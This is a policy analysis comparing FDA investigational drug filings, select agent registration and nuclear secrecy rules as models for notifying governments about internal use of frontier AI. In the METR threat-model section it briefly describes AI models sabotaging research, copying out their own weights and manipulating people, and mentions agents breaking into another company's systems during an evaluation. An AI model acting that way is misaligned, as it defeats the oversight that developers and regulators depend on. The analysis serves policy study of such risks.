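# Pre-use notification rules for dangerous private research, and what they suggest for AI

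## What is a pre-use notification regime, and why is one discussed for AI?

A pre-use notification regime requires a private party to tell the government before it starts a specified dangerous activity, even if it never sells anything. US law has several rules of roughly this kind. A drug company must file with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing an unapproved drug on people. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it holds Ebola virus or any other pathogen on an official list. The Atomic Energy Act makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher worked it out alone.

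Researchers who study AI policy are interested in such rules because AI companies now use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before most outsiders can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates for a recent case. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, but opened it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. The wait has not grown steadily longer (for GPT-5, the public record shows three weeks of outside testing before release, though OpenAI may have had the model for longer). During the wait, a capable system can be doing real work, and there is no sale or release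 to alert the government that it exists.

Most product regulation relies on the product being sold. Once a product is on the market, users complain, journalists investigate and competitors take it apart, so a regulator hears about problems even if the company would rather keep quiet. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI laws have inherited this assumption and that it fails when a developer uses a model internally. Outsiders can't observe such use, so officials know only what the company decides to tell them. This creates a circular problem, because a regulator needs information to begin oversight but can compel the company to provide it only through oversight.

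### The case that danger begins before release

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, briefly stated the worry in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025. METR accepts that testing before release is the right tool when the main risk falls on the customer, as with crash tests for cars or choking tests for toys. It argues that a powerful AI model is different because a company can endanger the public merely by possessing it or running it in-house, and it gives three ways this could happen.

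One is theft. After training, the model exists as a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A company can withdraw a model from its customers or tell its employees to stop using it, but neither step removes the risk that somebody steals the weights. Another is misuse by insiders. An employee could turn the model to private ends, and a safety test that comes after in-house use has begun does nothing to prevent this. Delaney and colleagues add that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters that customers meet. The last is a model that pursues goals its developer never intended. Working as an agent, it might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or manipulate people, and METR thinks this could happen even during training. (In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems during a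 cybersecurity evaluation.)

Theft is the weakest of these three arguments. Delaney and colleagues think an in-house model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to guard the weights as soon as they exist, but hardly a reason to worry more about the period before release than the period after. The other two arguments are stronger because employees and models inside the company can reach its training infrastructure, its security controls, and the code and data for the next model. A flaw that a person or model plants there could pass into later models.

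METR asked companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, improve security and monitoring, and disclose more, but it did not propose a duty to notify the government. It pointed out that society already expects pathogen researchers and nuclear developers to take strong precautions long before they deploy anything. This reasoning supports a notification rule only if companies will not do enough voluntarily and officials could do something useful with the notice.

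There is decent evidence for the first. A model that speeds up AI research is worth a lot to the company that keeps it, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's figure of an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. They also concede that disclosing a big shift of computing power towards internal research could tip off rivals and push them to do the same. They propose publishing summaries and sending the sensitive detail to regulators in confidence, which suits a notice to government better than it suits a public report.

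The premise about officials is weaker. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) recall that around 2010 commentators feared synthetic biology would soon let amateurs build pathogens, and that the feared disasters did not happen. They warn that regulators may regulate the wrong thing, and they found that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers towards a pandemic pathogen as the chatbots in one widely reported study. That comparison is dated, since it concerned what the public could learn from 2023 models, and it has no bearing on a model that acts by itself inside a company. Their more general question, whether a proposed rule would reduce the harm it is meant to address, still applies.

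### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment means the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a narrower definition that covers only systems available exclusively to the developer. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out too much. Suppose a company sells a model to the public and also lets it write training code for its successor, with access to the company's servers. The narrower definition stops covering that model on the day of its release, although its in-house work is as risky as before. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or running safety tests, and exclude routine office use.

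Kwon and Casper distinguish deployment from development: a deployed system is already performing tasks, while one in development has been built but is not yet operational. The distinction is useful, but a rule that applied only from deployment would start too late to address METR's worry about training. It is also unclear which existing laws cover in-house use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a chapter on the European Union's main AI statute, treats the statute's application to such use as an open question.

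### Notices, licences and secrets

People who call for AI "registration" or "licensing" often mean different things by the words. Five tools need keeping apart.

| Tool | What the law demands | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Tell the government before starting | A builder informs the Army Corps of Engineers before filling a wetland under certain standing permits |
| Registration | Enter your name on an official list | Large AI developers register with New York State under its RAISE Act |
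| Licence | Obtain permission for the activity itself | A utility needs a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence to run a reactor |
| Approval before sale | Show that a product is safe before marketing it | An aircraft maker needs federal certification for a new type of airliner |
| Classification | Keep information from people without clearance | Nuclear weapon designs |

Statutes use these labels loosely. Federal procedural law defines "license" to include a registration, as the Administrative Conference of the United States notes in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2015). The Conference, which advises agencies on procedure, places all permits on a line between exemption, where the law does not restrict an activity, and prohibition. General permits fall towards the lenient end. They cover a whole class of activity and may require no more than a notice. Towards the strict end, officials study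 each application individually.

The Conference's advice on choosing between them seems to count against a light rule for AI. It recommends case-by-case permits where an activity's effects are large and variable and the agency needs detailed information, and the most capable models seem to meet these conditions. But a case-by-case permit needs a standard for approval, and Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet write one for a general-purpose model. A notice can work without such a standard, at least at first, which is probably its main attraction.

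Approval before sale has a different weakness, which is that developers may deploy a system without approval, for instance inside the company. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier AI modelled on aircraft certification, lists this first among its implementation challenges. It proposes that developers obtain authorisation before training starts. That closes the gap, but it makes the scheme a licence to develop as well as an approval to sell.

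The three US precedents are of three different types. The drug rule requires a sponsor to notify the FDA, which can then stop the study. According to eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the current text of the FDA's regulations, an investigational new drug application (IND) is synonymous with a "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption", and it exempts the drug from the approval it would need before sale. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the IND takes effect thirty days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the study. FDA officials have also described the process as a sponsor giving notice.

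The pathogen rule is called registration but is in effect a licence. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together, covers select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a government list. A laboratory may not possess one until it holds a certificate. According to Stix and colleagues, it must first show plans for security, biosafety and incident response, as well as a security risk assessment by the Attorney General.

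The nuclear rule governs who may know certain information, not whether anyone must tell the government before starting a dangerous activity. The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data covers information on nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and the use of that material for energy. Under the "born secret" doctrine, such information is classified from the moment it is created.

### Trigger, clock, default, checks and lead time

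Comparing such different regimes requires a common set of questions, including what triggers the duty to notify. The trigger is an event or threshold, such as the first human dose or the possession of a listed pathogen. A good trigger has a date that both the notifier and the regulator can establish. Such a trigger may be hard to define for internal AI models because, as Kwon and Casper observe, a company can keep adjusting a model and connecting it to other systems without ever issuing a new version.

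The review clock is the fixed time the government has to respond before the activity may begin, which is thirty days for an ordinary IND. The default rule determines what happens if the government doesn't respond. Under the drug rule, the study may go ahead, while under the pathogen rule, the laboratory gets no certificate and so may not hold the agent. The default matters a great deal when an agency is short of staff, because the agency will let some bad projects through if it must object in time and hold up some good ones if it must approve them.

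California's and New York's AI laws provide no independent way to verify what a developer reports about internal use. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

Lead time is the interval between the government's being told and the first dangerous act. It is negative when the government learns afterwards:

- A company files on 1 March and starts on 5 April: lead time is 35 days.
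- A company starts on 1 March and the government finds out on 5 April: lead time is −35 days.

If officials had learned of Mythos Preview only from the public announcement, and if the first in-house use counts as the dangerous act, the lead time would have been −42 days. Both conditions are uncertain, because a company can brief officials privately and an early version may have been harmless. The review period guarantees a minimum lead time only if the company obeys the law. Otherwise, lead time depends on how quickly somebody notices.

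### Where others have looked for precedents

Stix and colleagues made the most direct search for rules that apply before release. They reviewed seven fields: biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, research reactors, experimental aircraft, new drugs, and medical devices. They kept the fields that met two conditions. An accident could resemble the AI accidents they feared, which were severe, wide-reaching, fast and hard to reverse, and a regulator already oversees a product that its maker can use before sale. That left biological agents, chemicals and pesticides. They found that agencies in these fields oversee possession, research and test marketing, usually through a permit. Applicants must show the work is safe to get the permit, which limits what they may do.

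The review includes only cases with oversight before release, so it can show that such rules exist and how they work, but not how common they are. The chemical case is also weaker than the summary suggests, because a company making small research quantities must assess the health risks and warn those exposed but need not notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Of the three precedents here, only the select agent rules are in the review's final selection. Drugs were among the seven fields, but secrecy rules such as Restricted Data were not. The primer's proposals for AI rely mainly on company policies and oversight boards, with selective sharing of information with governments, rather than on a statutory notice.

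In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) used a quite different method and identified different agencies. They scored federal agencies on five measures: how many restrictions their rules contain, what share of staff hold doctorates, how heavily they fine large companies, and how often their regulations use terms for risk assessment and for uncertainty. The EPA scored highest by a wide margin, followed by the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA also scored in the top 5%. The Department of Health and Human Services, the parent of the CDC, scored well too, but the team excluded it because its score seemed to come mostly from work other than regulation.

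They offered the ranking as a way to find case studies and warned against reading it as an endorsement. None of its five measures captures whether an agency hears of dangerous work before it starts, so it is little help in judging rules on early notice. They dropped a sixth measure, meant to identify rules on rare catastrophes, because it gave no valid results. The FDA's highest-scoring regulation was the one on food labelling.

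## What must a drug developer tell the FDA before the first human dose?

A developer must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The IND must describe the drug, how the developer makes it, what it did to animals and what the developer plans to do with human volunteers. The developer must then wait thirty days before giving the first dose. It need not tell the FDA anything before filing, even if the laboratory work has gone on for a decade. The rules for INDs are in Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

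### Who has to file

The duty falls on the sponsor, whoever initiates a study and takes responsibility for it. The sponsor is often a company, but it can also be a university, a government agency or a single doctor. A "clinical investigation" triggers the duty. The eCFR defines this as any experiment in which somebody gives a drug to at least one person, and it counts any use of a drug as an experiment except a doctor's use of a marketed drug in ordinary practice. Because a single dose is enough, it is easy to establish whether and when an investigation has begun.

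A researcher may study a drug already on the market without an IND if the study will not support a new use or new advertising claims, does not significantly raise the risk through a different dose, route or type of patient, and has the usual ethics review and consent. Doctors also need no IND to prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose.

The most important exemption here is for drugs intended solely for test-tube work or laboratory animals. These drugs are outside Part 312 if whoever ships them follows a separate FDA shipping rule. The exemption has no limit on time, quantity or toxicity. A company could spend ten years working on a compound that kills every rat that receives it, and Part 312 would not require the company to tell the FDA.

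### What the file contains

The sponsor signs a cover form on which it promises not to start until the IND is in effect. It also promises that an institutional review board (IRB), an independent ethics committee, will review and approve each study. Most of the rest falls under four headings:

- Animal and laboratory data. The sponsor summarises the drug's toxic effects and supplies full tables for each study that mainly supports the safety of the trial. It names the people who judged the results, and explains any study that did not follow the FDA's laboratory standards.
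- Manufacturing. The sponsor describes the ingredients, who makes them and how, the acceptable limits for purity and strength, and evidence that the drug stays stable for as long as the trial lasts.
- The protocol, or plan of the study. This covers who may take part, how many, the starting and maximum doses, and the tests that will show whether the drug is harming anyone.
- The investigators. The sponsor gives the names and qualifications of the doctors who will run the study, the places where they will run it, and the IRBs that will review it.

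The sponsor must also report any earlier human use and name any country that withdrew the drug for safety reasons, and the FDA can ask for anything else relevant. The animal section must contain the evidence on which the sponsor "has concluded that it is reasonably safe" to go ahead, and FDA reviewers then check that conclusion.

The FDA expects less detail for Phase 1, the first use in people, than for later phases. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 subjects and examines side effects and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 extends this to as many as several thousand. A Phase 1 protocol can be little more than an outline, with full detail only on the elements critical to safety, such as blood tests and vital sign monitoring. The FDA doesn't expect final manufacturing specifications until the end of the process.

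### Thirty days, and silence means yes

The review period starts on the day the FDA receives the file, and the agency confirms that date to the sponsor in writing. No investigator may give the drug to anyone until the period ends without a hold or the FDA allows the study to start sooner.

The FDA does not approve investigational new drug applications (INDs). Companies often say the agency has "cleared" an IND when the thirty-day review period has simply ended without a hold order. If the FDA sends written criticism without ordering a hold, its comments are advisory and the sponsor may lawfully ignore them.

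Emergency research on patients who cannot give consent is an exception. Such a study needs its own IND, and it cannot begin until the FDA authorises it in writing. The FDA must still answer within thirty days.

Ordinarily, a study can start without the FDA signing off on the filing, which spares the agency a great deal of paperwork. The FDA's drug centre received 1,855 INDs in 2024, or about seven each working day, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. Of these, 1,139 were commercial and 716 came from researchers. The centre also has to watch the trials already under way. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity* counts 15,124 INDs with some activity in 2025.

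### Clinical holds

The FDA can stop a Phase 1 study only if it finds one of five faults: the study would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury; the investigators lack the training to run it; the brochure that explains the drug to investigators is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete; the file does not contain enough information to assess the risk; or the study is for a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women because the drug might harm their fertility or future children. The FDA can stop a Phase 2 or Phase 3 study on the same grounds, or because its design is clearly too poor to meet its own objectives.

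The agency can put a trial on hold because the sponsor has submitted too little information, without showing that the drug is dangerous. Sponsors therefore don't gain by saying as little as possible and waiting for the deadline to pass, even though a trial may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond.

Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) explains that a full hold stops all the studies under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. It can give the order by telephone but must send a written explanation within thirty days. A running study that is put on hold may not enroll new subjects, and its patients should normally come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

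To get the hold lifted, the sponsor sends a complete response to every issue in the order. The FDA then has thirty calendar days to reply, but even if it misses that deadline, the sponsor must wait until the agency says the hold is over. Only a sponsor that has received no objection can treat the FDA's silence as permission to proceed.

### How often the FDA objects

The best detailed figures are from fiscal year 2013, when the drug centre received 1,410 first-time INDs and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the thirty days. The rate was a little higher for rare diseases (11.8%) than for others (8.3%). Companies and academic researchers each made about half the filings and received about half the holds.

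Of the 125 holds, 67 involved clinical problems, 60 product quality and 39 animal toxicology, and almost a third involved more than one of these. Only five of the 67 clinical cases involved a known danger that the sponsor hadn't addressed. The rest usually had weak safeguards, such as no clear rule for when to stop dosing a patient who reacts badly. Seven files lacked most or all of the manufacturing section. In about a third of the toxicology cases, though, animals had shown harm serious enough to rule out human dosing.

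Sponsors fixed 64 of the 125 within a year, with a median time on hold of 111 days. More than 95% of that year's filings were active within a year of submission. These figures don't show how many dangerous trials the rule prevented, because a sponsor that expects a review will drop some bad ideas before filing.

Newer figures are less complete, but they show that the hold rate varies over time. The FDA's centre for biological products, which handles vaccines and cell and gene therapies, put 26% of INDs on hold in fiscal 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% in the first three quarters of 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). Christopher Joneckis, the official who gave the figures, attributed the decline to earlier meetings with sponsors, better staff training and new internal procedures for imposing holds. If he is right, much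 of the decline came from how the agency and sponsors worked together, so the hold rate is a poor measure of how dangerous the drugs are.

Pink Sheet counted 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), the most in twelve years. This total does not show that the 8.9% rate has risen, because it is not a share of new filings. Medicines made from plants have fared worse. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that about a quarter of the 739 INDs the FDA received for them through 2020 ended their first review on hold or withdrawn. CGTLive (2024) reported that holds on cell and gene therapies lasted 6.2 months on average.

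Some people who deal with the FDA think the short review period itself leads to holds, because reviewers who run short of time stop a study to get more. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that questions tend to arrive on day 29, and that answering them can amount to a small marketing application. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, pointed to inexperienced sponsors and incomplete files, but also named workload as a factor. Both explanations are probably true of some cases. Because a study may proceed unless the FDA stops it by the deadline, a busy reviewer has to let it through, find a reason to stop it, or persuade the sponsor to wait.

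Outsiders rarely see any of this. Confidentiality rules bar the FDA from discussing individual files, so news of a hold comes from the sponsor, often because it has to explain the hold to its investors.

### Duties after the first dose

Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor must file a protocol amendment before it starts a new study, raises a dose beyond the current plan or makes another change that significantly affects safety. The study or change can proceed without another thirty-day wait, once the FDA has the amendment and the IRB has approved it, in either order. The thirty-day wait therefore protects subjects in the first study under an IND much better than those in later ones. If subjects face an immediate hazard, the sponsor can change the protocol at once and tell the FDA afterwards.

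Bad news has fixed deadlines, in calendar days:

| What the sponsor learns | Deadline | When the clock starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused | 7 days | When the sponsor first receives the information |
| Any other serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | 15 days | When the sponsor decides that the event qualifies |
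| Findings from other studies, including animal tests, that suggest a significant risk to people | 15 days | The same |
| A clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction | 15 days | The same |

A reaction is "unexpected" if the investigator's brochure does not list it, or lists only something milder. For example, if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of a patient's liver tissue is unexpected. There must also be some evidence that the drug caused the reaction, which keeps the FDA from being overwhelmed by reports of illnesses patients would have had anyway.

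A sponsor can delay the fifteen-day clock by deliberating, but not the seven-day clock, because the fifteen-day clock starts only once the sponsor decides that the information must be reported. The rules require sponsors to review safety information promptly but set no deadline for that review.

Every year, within sixty days of the anniversary of the date the IND took effect, the sponsor sends the FDA a progress report. It covers how many people entered each study, who died and of what, who dropped out after a bad reaction, what animal work the sponsor did, and what it plans next. The sponsor can wait until this report to disclose minor changes to a Phase 1 protocol, up to a year or so after making them.

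### One drug's calendar

A made-up example shows what the FDA knows about a drug and when. The dates are invented, but the order of the evidence follows Mikhail in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, an article by the head of the FDA's biologics centre. Animal data are usually ready first, then manufacturing data, then the clinical plan. The gap between the advice meeting and the filing is also realistic, as Nguyen puts the average at more than a year in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*.

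| Date | What happens | What the FDA knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | A chemist makes the compound and tries it on cells | Nothing |
| 2022 and 2023 | The company tests it in mice and picks it for development | Nothing |
| February 2024 | Formal toxicology studies begin in rats and dogs | Nothing |
| 10 September 2024 | The company asks FDA staff for advice at a meeting before filing | What the company chooses to present |
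| 15 October 2025 | The FDA receives the IND | The full file |
| 14 November 2025 | Thirty days pass without a hold | The full file, plus answers to any questions |
| 12 January 2026 | The first volunteer takes the first dose | That dosing could begin at any time |
| 2 March 2026 | A volunteer dies unexpectedly, the drug is a plausible cause, and the company hears the same day | The death, by 9 March at the latest |
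| 14 November 2026 | The IND is a year old | A full year's progress, by 13 January 2027 |

The lead time is 89 days from the filing. The law guarantees only 30 of those days, and fewer if the FDA lets the study start early. Things like IRB review and contracts with the clinic took up the other 59. If the advice meeting counts as notice, the lead time is 489 days, but the law did not require the company to ask for a meeting, and the FDA's advice there was not binding.

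The FDA knew nothing for the three and a half years before that meeting. If the dogs had died in 2024 and the company had abandoned the compound, the FDA might never have heard of it. If they had died in 2026, with the IND open, the company would probably have reported the deaths to the agency within fifteen days. Notification depends on whether the company plans to expose a person to the compound.

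Requiring notice only before the first human dose seems sensible for drugs. A stored compound can poison a careless chemist, but it poses little danger to the public until people take it, and most compounds never get that far. If developers had to report every compound, the FDA would receive many files about substances no patient will ever take. If METR is right about the dangers of in-house AI models, an AI rule that required notice only before the first outside use, as the IND rule does before the first human dose, would miss those dangers.

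### How the rule came about

US drug law has mostly grown after disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poison related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the product on animals or people, and more than 100 people died. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* recounts that the FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none. Congress responded with the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the FDA safety data before selling a new drug. If the agency did not respond within sixty days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling.

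The 1938 Act also let the FDA make rules for drugs still under study, but Junod notes that it did not use this power to regulate trials until 1961. Until then a company could hand an unapproved drug to doctors as an experiment without telling the agency.

Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed thalidomide as a sedative, often to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severely damaged limbs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, so the sixty-day review period never ran out. But Richardson-Merrell, the company seeking to sell it, had already given it to more than a thousand doctors for "investigational" use without notifying the FDA in advance, and some 20,000 Americans took it.

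The 1962 Drug Amendments let the FDA demand reports of animal tests before any human testing began, and the IND grew out of the regulations that followed. The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and companies could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected. A trial can still begin if the FDA does not object. This difference is reasonable because a first trial exposes a few dozen closely watched volunteers, while a launch may expose millions of people.

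The FDA rewrote its rules in March 1987, creating the present Part 312 and easing the requirements for early studies. The rewrite focused Phase 1 review on participants' safety and left review of scientific quality to later phases. Outline protocols and yearly reporting of minor changes are part of the same approach. Scheineson complains partly that reviewers have drifted away from it and now ask, before Phase 3, whether a drug works.

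### What changed in 2026

The thirty-day waiting period did not change in 2026, but the FDA is trying to shorten the time before it starts. In June the agency clarified how much manufacturing data a first human study needs, because companies afraid of a clinical hold had been sending too much. It expects this to save 6 to 12 months of development time (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026).

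The larger experiment is the Expedited IND Pilot. FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) first described a plan in which a sponsor would prepare its file with help from a "qualified research institution", such as an academic medical centre or a contract research firm. The FDA would review each part as it became ready. The thirty days would begin only when the last part arrived, and the agency might then let the study start before they ended. Participation is voluntary, and the FDA alone decides on holds. The agency launched the pilot on 15 September and took applications until 30 October (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* reports that the acting commissioner has since spoken of significant public interest.

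In *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, a lawyer's commentary on the plan, Wicks (2026) reads it as mainly changing what happens before the thirty-day review starts. She points out that the review can be shortened only so much, and that some of the biggest time savings may come from running ethics review and clinic contracts in parallel. She also asks whether the extra meetings will save FDA staff any work or only move it earlier.

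The pilot also gives the FDA early information about drugs, a side effect the agency does not advertise. A sponsor in the pilot shows the agency its animal data, and perhaps its plans for animal studies, before the rest of the file is finished. In the hypothetical calendar, that could give the FDA a detailed view of the drug many months before October 2025. But the agency would learn this only from companies that volunteered, and only about drugs already headed for human trials.

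The arrangement's obvious weak point is the institution's independence. It is supposed to give independent advice on a file that it is helping the sponsor prepare, and the FDA expects sponsors to pay these institutions directly once the pilot ends. The agency asked the public how to keep such advisers objective. Its main safeguard for now is that the advice is not binding, and FDA reviewers still have the full thirty days to disagree.

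## What must a laboratory do before it holds a listed pathogen?

A laboratory must obtain a certificate of registration from the government before it may possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen. This rule appears in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the current text of Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers agents dangerous to people. Part 73 sets no deadline for officials to decide, and a laboratory that hears nothing must keep waiting.

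Possession triggers the duty, so the laboratory's plans make no difference. A company that wants to sell a vaccine has the same duty as one that plans to leave the vial in a freezer for ten years. Possession is a much better trigger than the first human dose for addressing METR's worry about in-house AI models.

### What counts as holding one

The list in Part 73 includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses, and toxins such as ricin. The Department of Agriculture has parallel rules for agents that threaten crops and livestock. An asterisk marks the "Tier 1" agents, which pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Laboratories that hold these agents have extra duties.

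Genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus also counts, so a laboratory cannot avoid the rule by storing the virus as DNA. Toxins count only above a set amount per lead researcher, such as 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams for ricin. Anthrax spores in soil don't count unless somebody deliberately collects them.

Hospital and diagnostic laboratories need an exception because they cannot know what a patient's sample contains until they test it. They may handle the sample without registering, but once they identify a select agent they must report it (immediately, for the most dangerous agents) and usually must destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days. The government can therefore learn of these cases only after the laboratory has handled the pathogen. It received 1,484 such reports in 2024, according to the Federal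 Select Agent Program's annual report for that year.

### From application to certificate

The laboratory first names a Responsible Official, who has the authority to make staff follow the rules and must be physically present at the site. It then files a form that describes the building and the proposed work, and lists the agents and everyone who will have access to them.

The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records on the organisation, the Responsible Official, anyone who owns or controls the organisation, and each person who will have access to the pathogen. Public universities and government agencies are exempt from the institutional check, but their staff are still checked. Anyone who could get hold of the pathogen counts as having access, so an unapproved cleaner needs an approved escort if there is any chance they could reach it.

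In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 people whom the law bars from access. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, and most of the others were unlawful drug users. Four of the 18 appealed and none succeeded. A records check finds only people who have a record, which is probably why laboratories with Tier 1 agents must also assess each person's suitability and have staff report worrying behaviour by colleagues.

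The laboratory must also write three plans. The security plan covers locks, inventories, computer systems and visitors, and must be based on a risk assessment of the site. The biosafety plan explains how staff will contain each agent and decontaminate waste. The incident response plan covers theft, accidental release, bomb threats and severe weather. Every year the laboratory must review each plan and test it with a drill.

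Tier 1 laboratories need at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within fifteen minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. For smallpox, the rules also require a fourth barrier, an on-site security force, and Top Secret clearances for anyone who works with the virus unescorted.

Part 73 lets officials inspect a laboratory before they issue a certificate, and in practice they inspect every new applicant. Each certificate covers one location and the agents and activities it names. Certificates and individual access approvals last at most three years. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held certificates and 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. About a third of the organisations were academic and only 17% were companies.

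### How long registration takes

The programme doesn't publish an average processing time, but its annual report gives what happened to the fifteen new applications that were open at some point in 2024. Sorting them by the year they arrived shows how slow the process can be.

| Year the application arrived | Open during 2024 | Approved in 2024 | Withdrawn in 2024 | Still open at the end of 2024 |
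| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

One successful applicant had waited at least four years, and two that applied in 2022 were still waiting after at least two. But one that applied in 2024 received its certificate that year. The other evidence is an anecdote in *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the programme from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A senior official at a high-containment laboratory said that one of her researchers expected to wait a year. A year is a reasonable guess for a typical case, but the evidence for it is weak.

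It is also unclear who causes the delay. An applicant may still be building its laboratory or correcting faults that inspectors found. Writing up inspections probably accounts for little of the delay. The Federal Select Agent Program's 164 final inspection reports for 2025 took 19 business days on average, according to its summary for that year. The programme aims for 30 business days and met that target for 88% of the reports, down from 100% in each of the three years before. A lapse in government funding limited staffing from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and caused 19 of the 20 late reports. These figures cover all inspections, not just those of new applicants.

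Part 73 does require officials to decide within fourteen days in one related case, when a sponsor asks for an exemption for a trial product that contains a select agent. Another federal law must already authorise the study.

### What follows the certificate

Registration starts a running exchange between laboratory and government. Some events need approval in advance, while others need only a prompt report.

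| Event | What the laboratory must do | Does it have to wait? | 2024 figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New agent, room or type of work | Apply to amend the certificate | Yes | 960 amendments of all kinds approved after review |
| Restricted experiment | Send a written request with the scientific case | Yes | 2 requests, both approved |
| Moving an agent between organisations | Request authorisation, which lapses after 30 days | Yes | 231 approved, 188 completed |
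| Theft or loss | Report immediately to the programme and the police, then file a form within 7 days | No | 9 losses, no thefts |
| Release | Report immediately to the programme, then file a form within 7 days | No | 273 |

The amendment rule is much stricter than the equivalent rule for drugs, because a registered laboratory must get written approval before it changes anything on its certificate. In 2024 the programme approved 126 new work objectives and changes to 551 existing ones, so officials learn about new lines of research as well as new laboratories.

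Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for three types of work, called restricted experiments. The first gives a select agent resistance to a drug, if the agent isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. The second uses engineered DNA to make an extremely lethal toxin, currently only botulinum neurotoxin among the agents regulated for human health. The third gives the virus that causes COVID-19 features that made the earlier SARS virus dangerous.

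Such requests are rare. A review of CDC records, cited by Anderson-Samways and Acharya, found 113 enquiries about possible restricted experiments from 2014 to 2021. Only 20 met the definition, and officials refused 8 of those because the work could have compromised control of a human disease, so the approval step stopped some experiments that scientists wanted to do. The requests came from nine organisations, about 3% of those registered.

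Transfers need authorisation whether the agent comes from another US laboratory or from abroad. The recipient must confirm arrival within two business days, and must report any package that is more than 48 hours late.

The incident figures are less alarming than they first appear. "Release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal, as well as an escape from primary containment. Of the 273 releases in 2024, 231 exposed somebody. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and nobody fell ill. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing agent in the ninth.

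Unregistered laboratories filed 190 of the 273 release reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people exposed. These laboratories are allowed to handle select agents only in samples sent for testing, so most of the exposures must have come from samples that staff did not expect to contain one. No registration rule could have given advance notice of those exposures.

The programme also says that, since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no staff deaths and no reported illness or death among the public. This doesn't rule out illnesses among staff. The claim also depends on laboratories reporting honestly, and some have broken the rules without officials noticing for a long time.

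### From transfers to possession

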